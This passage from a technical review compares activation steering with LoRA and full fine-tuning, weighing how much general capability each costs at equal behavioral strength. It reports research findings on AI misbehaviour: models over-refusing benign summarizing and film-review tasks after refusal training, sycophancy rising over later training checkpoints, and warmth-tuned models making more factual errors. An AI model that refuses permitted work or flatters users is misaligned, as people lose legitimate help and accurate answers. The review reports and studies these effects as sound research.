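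At the matched level of sentiment, which a separate classifier scored, the 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B lost between 2 and 5 points on GSM8K. The 8-bit versions lost about the same amount, within the 3-point margin. At 4 bits, the pooled difference in loss was −1.7 points, with a 90 percent interval from −6.7 to +3.3, which is too wide to show either a difference or equivalence within the margin.

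In one set of runs, 4-bit compression alone cut Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 54.5 to 36.5 percent. Steering then appeared to lower accuracy by 8 points less in the 4-bit model than in the 16-bit one. Since the loss in the 16-bit model was only 2 to 5 points, this implies that steering improved the compressed model's math. Bhandari and Wade attribute the difference partly to the compressed model's lower starting accuracy, but a low starting point can only shrink a loss toward zero. Chance may account for much of the difference, which has an interval from −13.5 to −2.4 points.

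Three of these models also appear in Raj's study, where the average GSM8K loss was at least twice as large. The two results can both be right, because the studies steered different behaviors and chose steering strength differently. Raj looked for the strongest behavioral effect within the limit. Bhandari and Wade aimed for half of the largest effect they saw, and accepted a level only if the 16-bit model lost less than 10 points. That rule excludes large losses, although the first level they tried passed in most runs.

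Their second target, the length of written reasoning, gave less regular results. Once they had excluded coefficients with many failed generations, lengthening the reasoning lowered the 16-bit models' GSM8K scores by between 0.6 points (Qwen) and 2.3 points (Mistral). The 8-bit version of Llama fell by 23.1 points on average, but its runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32.7. Shortening barely worked. The models cut their reasoning by at most 12 to 30 percent, and slightly stronger steering made them return empty answers. Wolf and colleagues' smooth curve doesn't predict this sudden failure, and an operator couldn't foresee it by extrapolating from small coefficients. The range of usable coefficients also differed greatly between models. Qwen had almost no failures at coefficients up to 40 in either direction, while Mistral was reliable only up to 4.

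### Why MMLU can miss the damage

Bhandari and Wade call their original MMLU test "dose-blind". They steered only the last token position, so the model received the vector once per multiple-choice question. When the model writes out a solution, each new token becomes the last position, so the model receives the vector at every token and builds on text it wrote under steering.

A small risk per token can add up over a long answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that each steered token has a 0.1 percent chance of ruining the answer. Accuracy on one-token answers would fall by 0.1 percent of its starting value. Accuracy on 150-token solutions would fall by about 14 percent, since 0.999¹⁵⁰ is about 0.86. Real models sometimes correct their own mistakes, and most tokens in a solution aren't critical, but the same vector can still look harmless on a test with one-token answers and damaging on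 a test with long solutions.

MMLU questions can detect damage under other conditions, as they did when Bhandari and Wade steered every position. Because that check didn't hold behavior constant, we can use it to judge the test's sensitivity but not to decide whether steering fewer positions is better.

The same caution applies to any method that adds a vector to only a few prompt tokens. Steering strength depends on the number of steered positions as well as the coefficient. A vector at the start of the prompt can influence the answer only when later tokens attend to those positions, so we should expect a smaller capability loss but also a weaker behavior, which may fade in long answers. For a fair test, an experimenter would raise the coefficient until steering a few tokens produced as strong a behavior in long answers as steering every position, then compare the two on generated reasoning.

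Raj's benchmarks may differ in sensitivity for a related reason, perhaps because steering affects more tokens in some than in others. The study starts steering where the answer starts. If it did the same on the benchmarks, steering affected very few tokens in an MMLU answer but more in HellaSwag, which scores whole sentence endings token by token. Consistent with this, HellaSwag was often the benchmark closest to the limit for Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. For Llama 3.1 it was more often MMLU, so the number of steered tokens can't be the whole explanation.

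### Feature steering against prompting

*Mind the Performance Gap* also uses MMLU, but has the models reason in writing before choosing an answer. It steers them with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. Auto Steer relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. The tool generates examples with and without the requested behavior, finds the features that separate them, and returns a short list of features with the values to set.

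The researchers requested 14 behaviors, such as being humorous, concise or empathetic, from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on the same 171 questions. They compared Auto Steer, a plain instruction in the prompt, and the two combined. A judge model scored behavior out of 5.

| Method | 8B behavior | 8B accuracy | 70B behavior | 70B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
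| Prompt | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 18 points on the small model and 12 on the large one. The researchers conclude that prompting offers the best balance, which is reasonable advice for choosing between these settings, but they didn't compare the methods at equal strength. The prompt raised the average behavior score by only 0.20 on the small model and 0.02 on the large one, so the comparison shows only that a prompt with little effect does little harm. The 8B results for the combined method are more informative because it produced more of the behavior than Auto Steer alone and lost less accuracy. Auto Steer's full accuracy loss is therefore not necessary to produce the behavior.

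The averages also mix very different cases. Answers to exam questions already scored 4.9 for professionalism before any intervention, so steering could add little. Scores for humor and emotion started near 1 and rose to between 4 and 5 in most cases, and behaviors like these reduced accuracy the most. The 8B model's accuracy fell to 32.2 percent with humor and 33.3 percent with emotion.

Some of this loss may reflect a failure to state answers rather than lost knowledge, because the researchers marked any answer without the required answer tag as wrong. Such answers were mostly incoherent, and average coherence on the 8B model fell from 4.57 to 2.24 out of 5. It hardly matters to a user whether the model forgot the answer or failed to state it, but a count of missing tags would have helped show what steering damages. The researchers also tested only the vendor's default strength, which may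 be too strong for the smaller model.

### Perplexity and MMLU along a strength scale

In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted results across a range of steering strengths rather than at a single default setting. They steered layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with four kinds of vector, including mean-difference vectors and sparse-autoencoder features. They scaled each vector to length 1, then multiplied it by up to 300.

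Perplexity on web text began to rise at a scale of about 40 for all four methods. Accuracy on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question, stayed close to normal below a scale of 50, dropped steeply between 50 and 150, and ended near zero. Guessing would score 25 percent on MMLU and 10 percent on MMLU-Pro, so a model near zero has presumably stopped giving valid answers. A quadratic loss would roughly match this flat stretch followed by a steep fall. The measurements are coarse because they use only five questions per MMLU subject and vectors for only three targets (anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories).

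The larger problem is that these curves plot capability against steering scale. Soo and colleagues measured behavior separately, on 33-token continuations of "I think". The curves show that a scale of 30 is safe for MMLU, but not how much anger or conspiracy it adds to the model's output.

At low scales, MMLU-Pro accuracy rose slightly for three of the four methods. Soo and colleagues suggest that the vectors may act as mild, helpful noise. Yang and colleagues found evidence against this in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. When they reversed vectors that had improved MMLU, some of the gains disappeared or turned into losses, whereas random noise should help equally in both directions. If vectors for some concepts raise accuracy and others lower it, an average over concepts can show little change despite the losses from individual vectors.

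Averaging over benchmarks can hide damage in the same way. Yang and colleagues combine eleven side-effect measures into one score with equal weights. On Gemma-2-9B-it, the trained method A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2 with a combined degradation of 0.12, or 12 percent of each measure's range on average. A 50-point drop in math would add less than 0.05 to this score. Their suite contains both kinds of test, scoring MMLU from the probabilities of the candidate answers and math from solutions of up to 1,024 tokens. The individual measures rank the steering methods differently, especially on the 2B model.

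### Three explanations for "no MMLU loss"

Many steering papers report no change in MMLU scores. The steering may have been too weak to have much effect, MMLU may not have detected the damage, or there may have been no damage. Three more measurements can usually distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation | Target behavior at this setting | MMLU at much higher strength | Written-out math at this setting |
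|---|---|---|---|
| Weak steering | Barely changes | Falls | Little change |
| Insensitive test | Changes clearly | Stays flat even when generated text breaks down | Falls |
| No real harm | Changes clearly | Falls | No loss, with a narrow interval |

The second measurement is the one researchers most often leave out. It takes little work, because they only have to keep raising the coefficient until the model writes nonsense and check whether the benchmark score drops. Bhandari and Wade's first MMLU test would have failed this check. A test can pass it and still miss capability losses at moderate strength, so the written-out math is needed as well.

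Wolf and colleagues recorded the probability of the correct answer, which is a more sensitive measure than accuracy on a multiple-choice test. Accuracy falls only when another option becomes more probable than the correct answer. If steering lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.90 to 0.60 on every question, accuracy stays at 100 percent.

On these criteria, Raj's settings at the 3-point limit mostly resemble the second row, because the behavior changed, multiple-choice scores mostly stayed the same, and GSM8K fell. The best candidate for the third row is reasoning length in Qwen2.5-7B, where GSM8K fell by 0.6 points at the matched level. Bhandari and Wade interpolated this figure because their nearest capability measurements were about two to four coefficient steps away. The low end of Soo and colleagues' curves can't be placed in any row without behavior scores at the same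 scales.

### No weight updates to compare with

All of these experiments measure capability loss from steering alone, at one strength or several, so they cannot rank steering against weight updates. *Mind the Performance Gap* includes no fine-tuned models or trained adapters, and neither do the studies by Raj, Bhandari and Wade and by Soo and colleagues. If steering lowers a GSM8K score by 10 points, a LoRA adapter tuned to the same behavioral gain might lower it by 2 points or 20. The experiments also don't test steering at its best, because they mostly used mean-difference vectors and autoencoder features, and Yang and colleagues found that trained vectors tend to achieve more of the target behavior for the same side effects.

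Yang and colleagues tested LoRA and full fine-tuning at a single strength each, but most of their steering methods at 14. Their data therefore allow a comparison between LoRA and a steering curve only at the one behavioral strength the adapter reached.

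## Studies of LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal learning

Researchers who study weight updates usually call capability cost *forgetting* and success on the target *learning*. LoRA has a reputation for forgetting less than full fine-tuning, but it often learns less too, so we have to compare the two at equal learning. Most of the evidence comes from studies that teach models skills such as programming and measure learning with a test score instead of behavioral strength.

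### Learning-forgetting curves for code and math

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on code and on math, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. For each subject, they trained separately on questions with answers, for up to 16 epochs (passes through the data), and on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages. They searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for each method.

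"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, or with GSM8K. It measured forgetting with the average accuracy on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to), where a higher average means that the model retained more. Plotting retention against learning for each length of training gives a learning-forgetting curve, which is a behavior-capability frontier in which training time controls strength.

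After 20 billion tokens of raw code, the rank-256 LoRA adapter had a retention score of 61.7 percent and full fine-tuning had 54.5 percent, a gap of 7.2 points. But full fine-tuning had also learned more, scoring 26.3 percent on HumanEval against LoRA's 22.4 percent. After 4 billion tokens, full fine-tuning had scored 21.8 percent on HumanEval, close to LoRA's final score, and its retention was 59.9 percent. The retention gap at nearly equal learning was therefore only 1.8 points, so about three quarters of the original gap came from LoRA having learned less.

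The table pairs checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with similar learning scores in all four experiments. All scores are percentages.

| Training data | LoRA rank 256: learning | LoRA: retention | Full fine-tuning: learning | Full: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code questions | 49.8 (4 epochs) | 63.1 | 49.7 (8 epochs) | 44.6 |
| Raw code | 22.4 (20B tokens) | 61.7 | 21.8 (4B tokens) | 59.9 |
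| Math questions | 62.5 (4 epochs) | 59.9 | 64.1 (2 epochs) | 59.9 |
| Raw math text | 20.3 (16B tokens) | 62.0 | 22.4 (4B tokens) | 62.9 |

LoRA has a large advantage only on code questions, and the choice of checkpoint inflates it. Full fine-tuning had reached 47.0 percent on HumanEval by epoch 4, with a retention of 51.2. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the standard error is up to 3.9 points, too large to reliably distinguish 47.0 from 49.8. Using the epoch-4 checkpoint reduces the retention gap from 18.5 points to 11.9, which is still large. In math, full fine-tuning did as well as LoRA or slightly better. Lower ranks can't be compared on code questions because they never learned enough. At epoch 4, rank 16 scored 35.8 percent and rank 64 scored 41.7 percent.

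An unmatched comparison can be far more misleading than this. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small and older language model, on several tasks in turn. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 points on the earlier tasks, and LoRA lost 0.6. Yet full fine-tuning still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5 percent against 59.5. It must have learned the tasks much better than LoRA did, so LoRA had less accuracy to lose.

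### What a learning-rate sweep changes

Biderman and colleagues ran each method at the learning rate where it learned best. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* that this choice produced LoRA's apparent advantage. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch, then applied full fine-tuning and LoRA at several learning rates, saving checkpoints along the way. When they pooled the checkpoints from all learning rates, they found that for every LoRA checkpoint, a fully fine-tuned one had learned at least as much and forgotten less. They report the same result for Llama 2 7B on the math questions that Biderman and colleagues used.

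When they kept only the best learning rate for each method, LoRA again learned less and forgot less. Full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate. Biderman and colleagues' sweep suggests its rate can be lowered, since full fine-tuning learned nearly as well at several learning rates as at its best one, while LoRA learned well only at its best.

I don't think this overturns the result on code questions. At 7 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues tested only math, where full fine-tuning was already slightly ahead. Their result also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Full fine-tuning came out ahead when it used the same optimizer as the model's original training. For Llama 2 that was AdamW, but Biderman and colleagues used LionW. More surprisingly, higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better trade-off, which is hard to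 reconcile with the idea that a low rank protects old abilities.

Smaller studies don't agree on a ranking either. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that full fine-tuning lost more of the model's original language-modeling ability than LoRA did at equal fit to the training task. In a learning-rate sweep on one task, however, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at high rates. In one comparison in *Least but not Last* (2026), the two methods reached nearly equal accuracy (92.95 percent for LoRA and 92.93 for full fine-tuning), and LoRA forgot slightly more (6.62 against 5.30). On another dataset in the same work, LoRA learned more and forgot less.

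A badly chosen learning rate can also change how adapter methods rank on forgetting. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with five other adapter methods. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, LoRA forgot the most, but its learning rate there, selected only for task performance, was unusually high.

### Distance from the original model

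If neither the method nor the rank settles how much a model forgets, something else should predict it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proposed the change in the model's answers on the new task. They measured it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single prompt is

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) ln[π₀(y)/π(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model assigns to answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and the sum runs over all answers. The KL divergence is zero if training leaves every probability unchanged. It becomes large when an answer that was likely becomes rare.

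Suppose, as an invented example, that a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. Two trained models are equally good at it:

| Answer | Original model | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| B (correct) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| C (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL from original | 0 | 0.18 | 1.40 |

P and Q both answer correctly 96 percent of the time. P keeps the original ratio of A to B, so its sum is 0.6 ln(0.60/0.72) + 0.2 ln(0.20/0.24) + 0.2 ln(0.20/0.04), or about 0.18. Q favors B instead and is nearly eight times as far from the original. Training on examples that nearly always use answer B could produce Q.

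Shenfeld and colleagues expected this difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning imitates supplied answers, while reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers and reinforces the successful ones. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already gives, so it tends to produce something like P. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B on math, science questions and tool use (calling external programs) under many settings, and compared the frontiers. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar new-task scores, supervised fine-tuning lost much more, most sharply in math.

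To find out why, they built a toy task in which a small network sees a handwritten digit and can answer with any digit of the same parity, odd or even. They had first trained the network on both this task and classifying pictures of clothing, and they measured how much of the clothing task it forgot. A quadratic function of KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 to 58 percent for the size of the change in weights, depending on the measure, and 52 to 55 percent for the size of the change in activations. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original network's answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the content of the training examples mattered more than the algorithm.

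KL divergence tracks forgetting less closely in language models, where the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71, than in the toy task, where the R² was 0.96. (The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the toy-task figure.) *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of just 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and some models with a larger KL divergence forgot less. It estimated KL divergence from only 100 examples, so noise probably explains part of the disagreement.

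An experimenter could compute KL divergence as easily for a steered model as for a retrained one, because it requires only output probabilities. I would be cautious about using it to compare the two. In the earlier two-input example, the steering vector and the three weight updates would all have the same KL divergence on the target input but different effects on the unrelated one. Shenfeld and colleagues tested only trained weights, whose effects on old and new tasks may be more closely linked than those of steering.

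### Gentler supervised training

Supervised fine-tuning may not have to cause as much forgetting as Shenfeld and colleagues found. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use at different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples per training step). A model trained with gentler settings scored 1.03 points lower on tool use than the model that learned most, but 9.27 points higher on a set of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. The 1.03-point gap is one question on the 97-question tool-use test, so for practical purposes the two models had learned equally well.

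Joshi and colleagues also returned to the case in *Retaining by Doing* where supervised fine-tuning caused the most forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU questions. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched the gains of reinforcement learning with essentially no loss on the other tests. Shenfeld and colleagues had also varied the learning rate, so a sweep doesn't guarantee a fair result unless it includes settings gentle enough to preserve old abilities. Joshi and colleagues found that self-distillation, which trains a model on its own answers, works over a wider range of settings, which is convenient for anyone who can't run a large search.

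Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, held learning fixed by comparing checkpoints that had reached the same training loss. They fine-tuned four models of 1 billion parameters on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant. Models trained at higher learning rates scored lower on six general tasks, and their internal representations had rotated further from the original model's.

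Their explanation is that the rotation grows roughly in proportion to the step size, while the improvement in loss grows more slowly. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 3 units and rotates the representations by 1, and a step twice as large lowers the loss by 4 and rotates them by 2. Lowering the loss by 12 then takes four small steps or three large ones. If the rotations add up, the small steps rotate the representations by 4 in total and the large ones by 6. Equal training loss is only a rough stand-in for equal behavior, because two models can fit the same conversations equally well and still behave differently on new ones.

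### Training a behavior

Steering usually targets a behavior such as sycophancy, and there is much less evidence about forgetting when models are trained on behaviors like this. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five models on 3,667 replies they had rewritten in a warmer style. They used LoRA for the four open models and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o. Warmth, measured automatically, rose mostly during the first two epochs and then leveled off, so they tested the models at epoch 2.

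MMLU and GSM8K scores hardly changed, except that the smallest model, Llama 8B, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. But on questions about facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the error rate of the models fine-tuned for warmth was 7.4 points higher on average. To check whether fine-tuning alone caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Errors rose by at most 3 points and in some conditions fell by as much as 13. Asking for warmth in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) also raised errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

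So some of the loss seems to come with warmth, whatever method produces it. A steering vector that made a model equally warm might well make it equally unreliable. In that case, a study that tested only LoRA would wrongly attribute the loss to the adapter. Ibrahim and colleagues tracked warmth across checkpoints but report the capability benchmarks only at epoch 2, which gives one point on each model's curve of capability against warmth.

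*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports results for ten checkpoints of an adapter on Gemma-3-4B. Sycophancy was lowest at epoch 0.4, at 23 percent, and accuracy on one of the two prompts peaked there at 73 percent. By epoch 2, sycophancy had risen to 32 percent and accuracy had fallen to 60 percent. Testing only the final checkpoint would therefore understate how much the adapter can reduce sycophancy and overstate the accompanying loss of accuracy. Each figure comes from 100 questions, so the rise in sycophancy could be chance, and accuracy on those questions doesn't measure general capability.

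A high learning rate can also strengthen a behavior while making the model's text less usable. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) trains personas into Qwen3-4B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Higher rates amplified the trait but left the models "quite incoherent". *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) comes close to the design needed to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on a behavior. It trains a sycophantic persona with adapters of several ranks and with full-parameter updates, and examines how the persona carries over to other subjects. Scoring each of these models on general benchmarks, and pairing those with equal sycophancy, would give the comparison that the skill studies can only approximate.

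### Drawing a cost curve for a weight update

An experimenter can weaken a weight update by stopping training earlier, lowering the learning rate, penalizing changes during training, or multiplying the finished adapter by a number below 1. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a stronger penalty on changes reduced forgetting but also reduced or slowed learning. The method lost roughly 4 fewer points than plain LoRA.

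To draw the curve, the experimenter trains at several learning rates, saves checkpoints, and measures the behavior and general capability at each one. After discarding every checkpoint that another beats on both measures, they can read off the smallest capability loss at the required strength. Joshi and colleagues instead choose the largest gain within a permitted amount of forgetting, much as Raj did for steering coefficients. The experimenter then needs to retest the chosen checkpoint on new questions, as with a chosen steering coefficient.

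Evaluating saved checkpoints takes little extra compute, but the results can understate what a short training run would achieve. Most training schedules lower the learning rate toward the end, and a checkpoint from the middle of a long run hasn't been through that phase. Biderman and colleagues avoided this problem in their main question-and-answer experiments by training a separate model for each number of epochs.

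They didn't do this in another experiment, on Tülu-v2-mix, a dataset of conversations and varied tasks, but its results show how much the stopping point matters. GPT-4 scored conversation quality out of 10.

| Checkpoint | Full: conversation | Full: retention | LoRA rank 256: conversation | LoRA: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 2 | 5.83 | 66.0% | 5.79 | 65.3% |
| Epoch 6 | 5.86 | 62.1% | 5.89 | 62.9% |

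Conversation quality was nearly the same in all four cases. Full fine-tuning had retained slightly more at epoch 2, but LoRA had retained slightly more by epoch 6. Over those four epochs, full fine-tuning lost 3.9 points of retention, and its conversation score improved by only 0.04, which is well within the noise. Measuring only at epoch 6 would lead researchers to attribute the 3.9-point loss to learning the behavior, even though the model already had the behavior at epoch 2.

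Researchers make the same mistake if they compare a carefully chosen steering coefficient with an adapter trained until its loss stopped falling. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) guards against a similar bias by training the competing method at five or six learning rates and comparing each result with a single run of its own method. A steering study could do the same for LoRA with a few more training runs.

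## Direct comparisons of tuned steering with tuned adapters

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, an early test of steering alongside fine-tuning, reported that mean-difference vectors could shift behavior further in models already changed by fine-tuning or a system prompt, with minimal loss of capability. This result doesn't show whether fine-tuning alone would reduce capability more than steering alone for the same change in behavior.

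### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *AXBENCH*. They tested whether each method could make the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. For every concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the unmodified Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary answers. Mean-difference vectors used both sets, while LoRA and full fine-tuning trained only on the answers that included the concept.

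A judge model gave each new answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2. The concept score is for how well the answer incorporates the concept, the instruct score for how closely it relates to the instruction, and the fluency score for how well it reads. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruct + 1/fluency)

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero, so an answer that talks about the bridge and ignores the question gets zero. However, the overall score mixes behavioral strength with side effects, so two methods with the same overall score may differ in behavioral strength. For example, an answer with 1 for concept, 2 for instruct and 2 for fluency gets 1.5 overall, and so does an answer with 2, 1 and 2, though the second expresses the concept more strongly and strays further from the question.

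Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept for the steering methods. They generated up to 128 tokens for each of ten instructions, chose the strength with the best overall score on five of the instructions, and reported the score on the other five. Prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning had only one setting each.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
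| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.637 | 0.714 | not tested | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting performed best on average, followed by the fine-tuning methods, and Wu and colleagues concluded that steering was still far behind both. Tuning can't explain the gap, because it favored steering, which used the best of 14 strengths.

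The ranking depends on what counts as fine-tuning. LoReFT, the best method after prompting, trains a low-rank change to the model's activations and leaves the weights frozen. Wu and colleagues group it with fine-tuning, but it is closer to the input-dependent steering in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* than to LoRA. Their own method, ReFT-r1, trains one vector per concept to both detect and produce that concept. It did about as well as LoRA at the earlier layer of each model and clearly worse at the later layer.

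Training alone doesn't make a vector effective. Wu and colleagues trained a vector only to imitate the positive examples, and it scored 0.07 or less in every setting. Xu and colleagues' imitation-trained vector, however, worked well on a personality test. The studies used different behaviors and scaled their vectors differently, so neither result shows what trained vectors can do in general.

AxBench also provides little evidence about capability loss. The instruct and fluency scores come from the same short answers as the concept score, so they could miss a decline in arithmetic or factual recall. Higher steering strengths lowered the instruct score for every steering method, but Wu and colleagues tested LoRA at only one strength, so AxBench doesn't show how LoRA's instruct score changes with strength.

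*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly defends sparse autoencoders against this result. Wu and colleagues had relied on automatically written descriptions of what each feature represents, and acknowledged that poor descriptions might partly explain the low scores. If a feature's description is wrong, steering with it will produce the wrong concept, even if the steering itself works well.

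Jørgensen and Hansen found that steering with features they had labeled using Stack Exchange posts came close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA but stayed below prompting. Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by subject. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well this share predicted each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. They tested each feature at 20 strengths on Gemma-2-9B.

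The rebuttal presents the choice of a separate strength for each feature as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report that they also chose one for each concept. Better labels and better features therefore probably explain most of the improvement. The comparison with LoRA is approximate because LoRA's reference score comes from a different set of concepts and because Jørgensen and Hansen had already filtered out features that were unlikely to steer well.

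### Ten training examples per task

AxBench trained LoRA on 72 answers per concept. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* used only ten prompts with completions per task, plus ten more for validation. Across 11 tasks and four models, it compared ordinary steering with a fixed coefficient, rank-1 LoRA, a rank-1 version of ReFT (representation fine-tuning, the family that includes LoReFT), and a new method called CLAS.

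CLAS replaces the residual stream vector h with

h + (c·h + c₀)d

The direction d comes from a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept from the model's activations. The researchers trained the probe on up to 200 labeled prompts, then learned c and c₀ from the ten completions. The coefficient in parentheses varies from token to token, so CLAS closely resembles a rank-1 adapter whose output direction is fixed in advance. LoRA learned both its output direction and its input weights from the ten completions. CLAS therefore had an advantage in supervision, although labeling a prompt takes less work than writing a completion.

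Much of CLAS's success comes from the trained coefficient. In Qwen2.5-7B, CLAS averaged 86.5 percent across the tasks with the probe's direction as d, and still averaged 72.4 percent with a random direction. A random direction with a fixed coefficient scored only 32.0 percent. Therefore, if CLAS outperforms LoRA, that is not evidence that a fixed vector would too.

Two of the target tasks show how much the ranking can change. In the GSM8K task, the prompt tells the model to give only the final answer, and the intervention is meant to make it reason step by step anyway. A program checks whether the answer is correct. In the ToxicChat task, the intervention is meant to make the model refuse toxic requests. For both targets, the researchers tested the modified models on all 11 tasks, which include translation, coding, summarizing and rewriting film reviews.

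Their published averages include the target task, so a large gain in refusals can offset losses on other tasks. The table below shows the average change, in percentage points, over the other ten tasks.

| Model and method | GSM8K: target accuracy | GSM8K: other tasks | ToxicChat: target accuracy | ToxicChat: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmodified | 32 | | 83 | |
| LoRA | 76 | −4.2 | 100 | −20.1 |
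| Fixed coefficient | 30 | −1.4 | 96 | −4.3 |
| CLAS | 88 | +1.4 | 97 | −15.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unmodified | 24 | | 30 | |
| LoRA | 80 | −2.0 | 100 | −29.5 |
| Fixed coefficient | 54 | −11.8 | 90 | −18.0 |
| CLAS | 92 | −6.2 | 95 | −12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, unmodified | 34 | | 49 | |
| LoRA | 98 | −5.8 | 100 | −42.0 |
| Fixed coefficient | 78 | −15.7 | 98 | −12.8 |
| CLAS | 96 | −6.5 | 100 | −37.9 |

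Few of these pairs have exactly equal behavioral strength, but some can still be compared. If one method produces more of the behavior and does less damage, weakening it to match the other should only increase its advantage, as long as damage grows with strength. By this reasoning, LoRA beat the fixed coefficient on GSM8K in both Llama models. In Qwen, the fixed coefficient didn't work, scoring 30 percent against 32 for the unmodified model, so its small loss there can't be used to compare the methods. CLAS beat LoRA in Qwen and roughly tied with it in the 70B model. In the 8B model, CLAS produced more step-by-step reasoning but did more damage, so the comparison is unresolved.

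On ToxicChat, the fixed coefficient did best in two of the three models. In the 70B model, it reached 98 percent on the target and lost 12.8 points on the other tasks, while LoRA reached 100 percent and lost 42.0. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 82 percent on the target without modification. The fixed coefficient raised that to 96 percent and lost 2.3 points on the other tasks, while LoRA left it at 82 and lost 11.5.

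A weight update can in principle be more selective than a fixed vector, so LoRA should have been well suited to refusing toxic requests, but ten examples may have been too few for it to learn which requests to refuse. The losses in Qwen look more like excessive refusal than lost knowledge. LoRA left MMLU unchanged and lowered GSM8K by 8 points, but it lowered the film-review score by 62 points and the summarizing score by 78. Some of the texts to summarize contained adult material, so the researchers don't regard every refusal to summarize as damage. With the fixed coefficient, the film-review score fell by only 3 points, but the summarizing score still fell by 51.

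LoRA's perfect scores also make it hard to tell whether the methods were equally strong. Once a model refuses every toxic test prompt, the test can't measure how far the intervention exceeded what was needed. The side-effect tests used different prompts, which stated the task explicitly. With those prompts, LoRA raised the 8B model's refusal score by 56 points, compared with 46 for the fixed coefficient and 42 for CLAS. Some of LoRA's extra damage may therefore come from inducing the behavior more strongly.

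### How much the LoRA recipe matters

The ToxicChat result also depends on how the researchers trained the adapters. They tried 20 values of the fixed coefficient on each task and scored the model's generated answers. For LoRA, they used one learning rate for every model and task in the main comparison and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Validation loss measures how well the model predicts ten reference completions, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not have the best balance of refusals and side effects.

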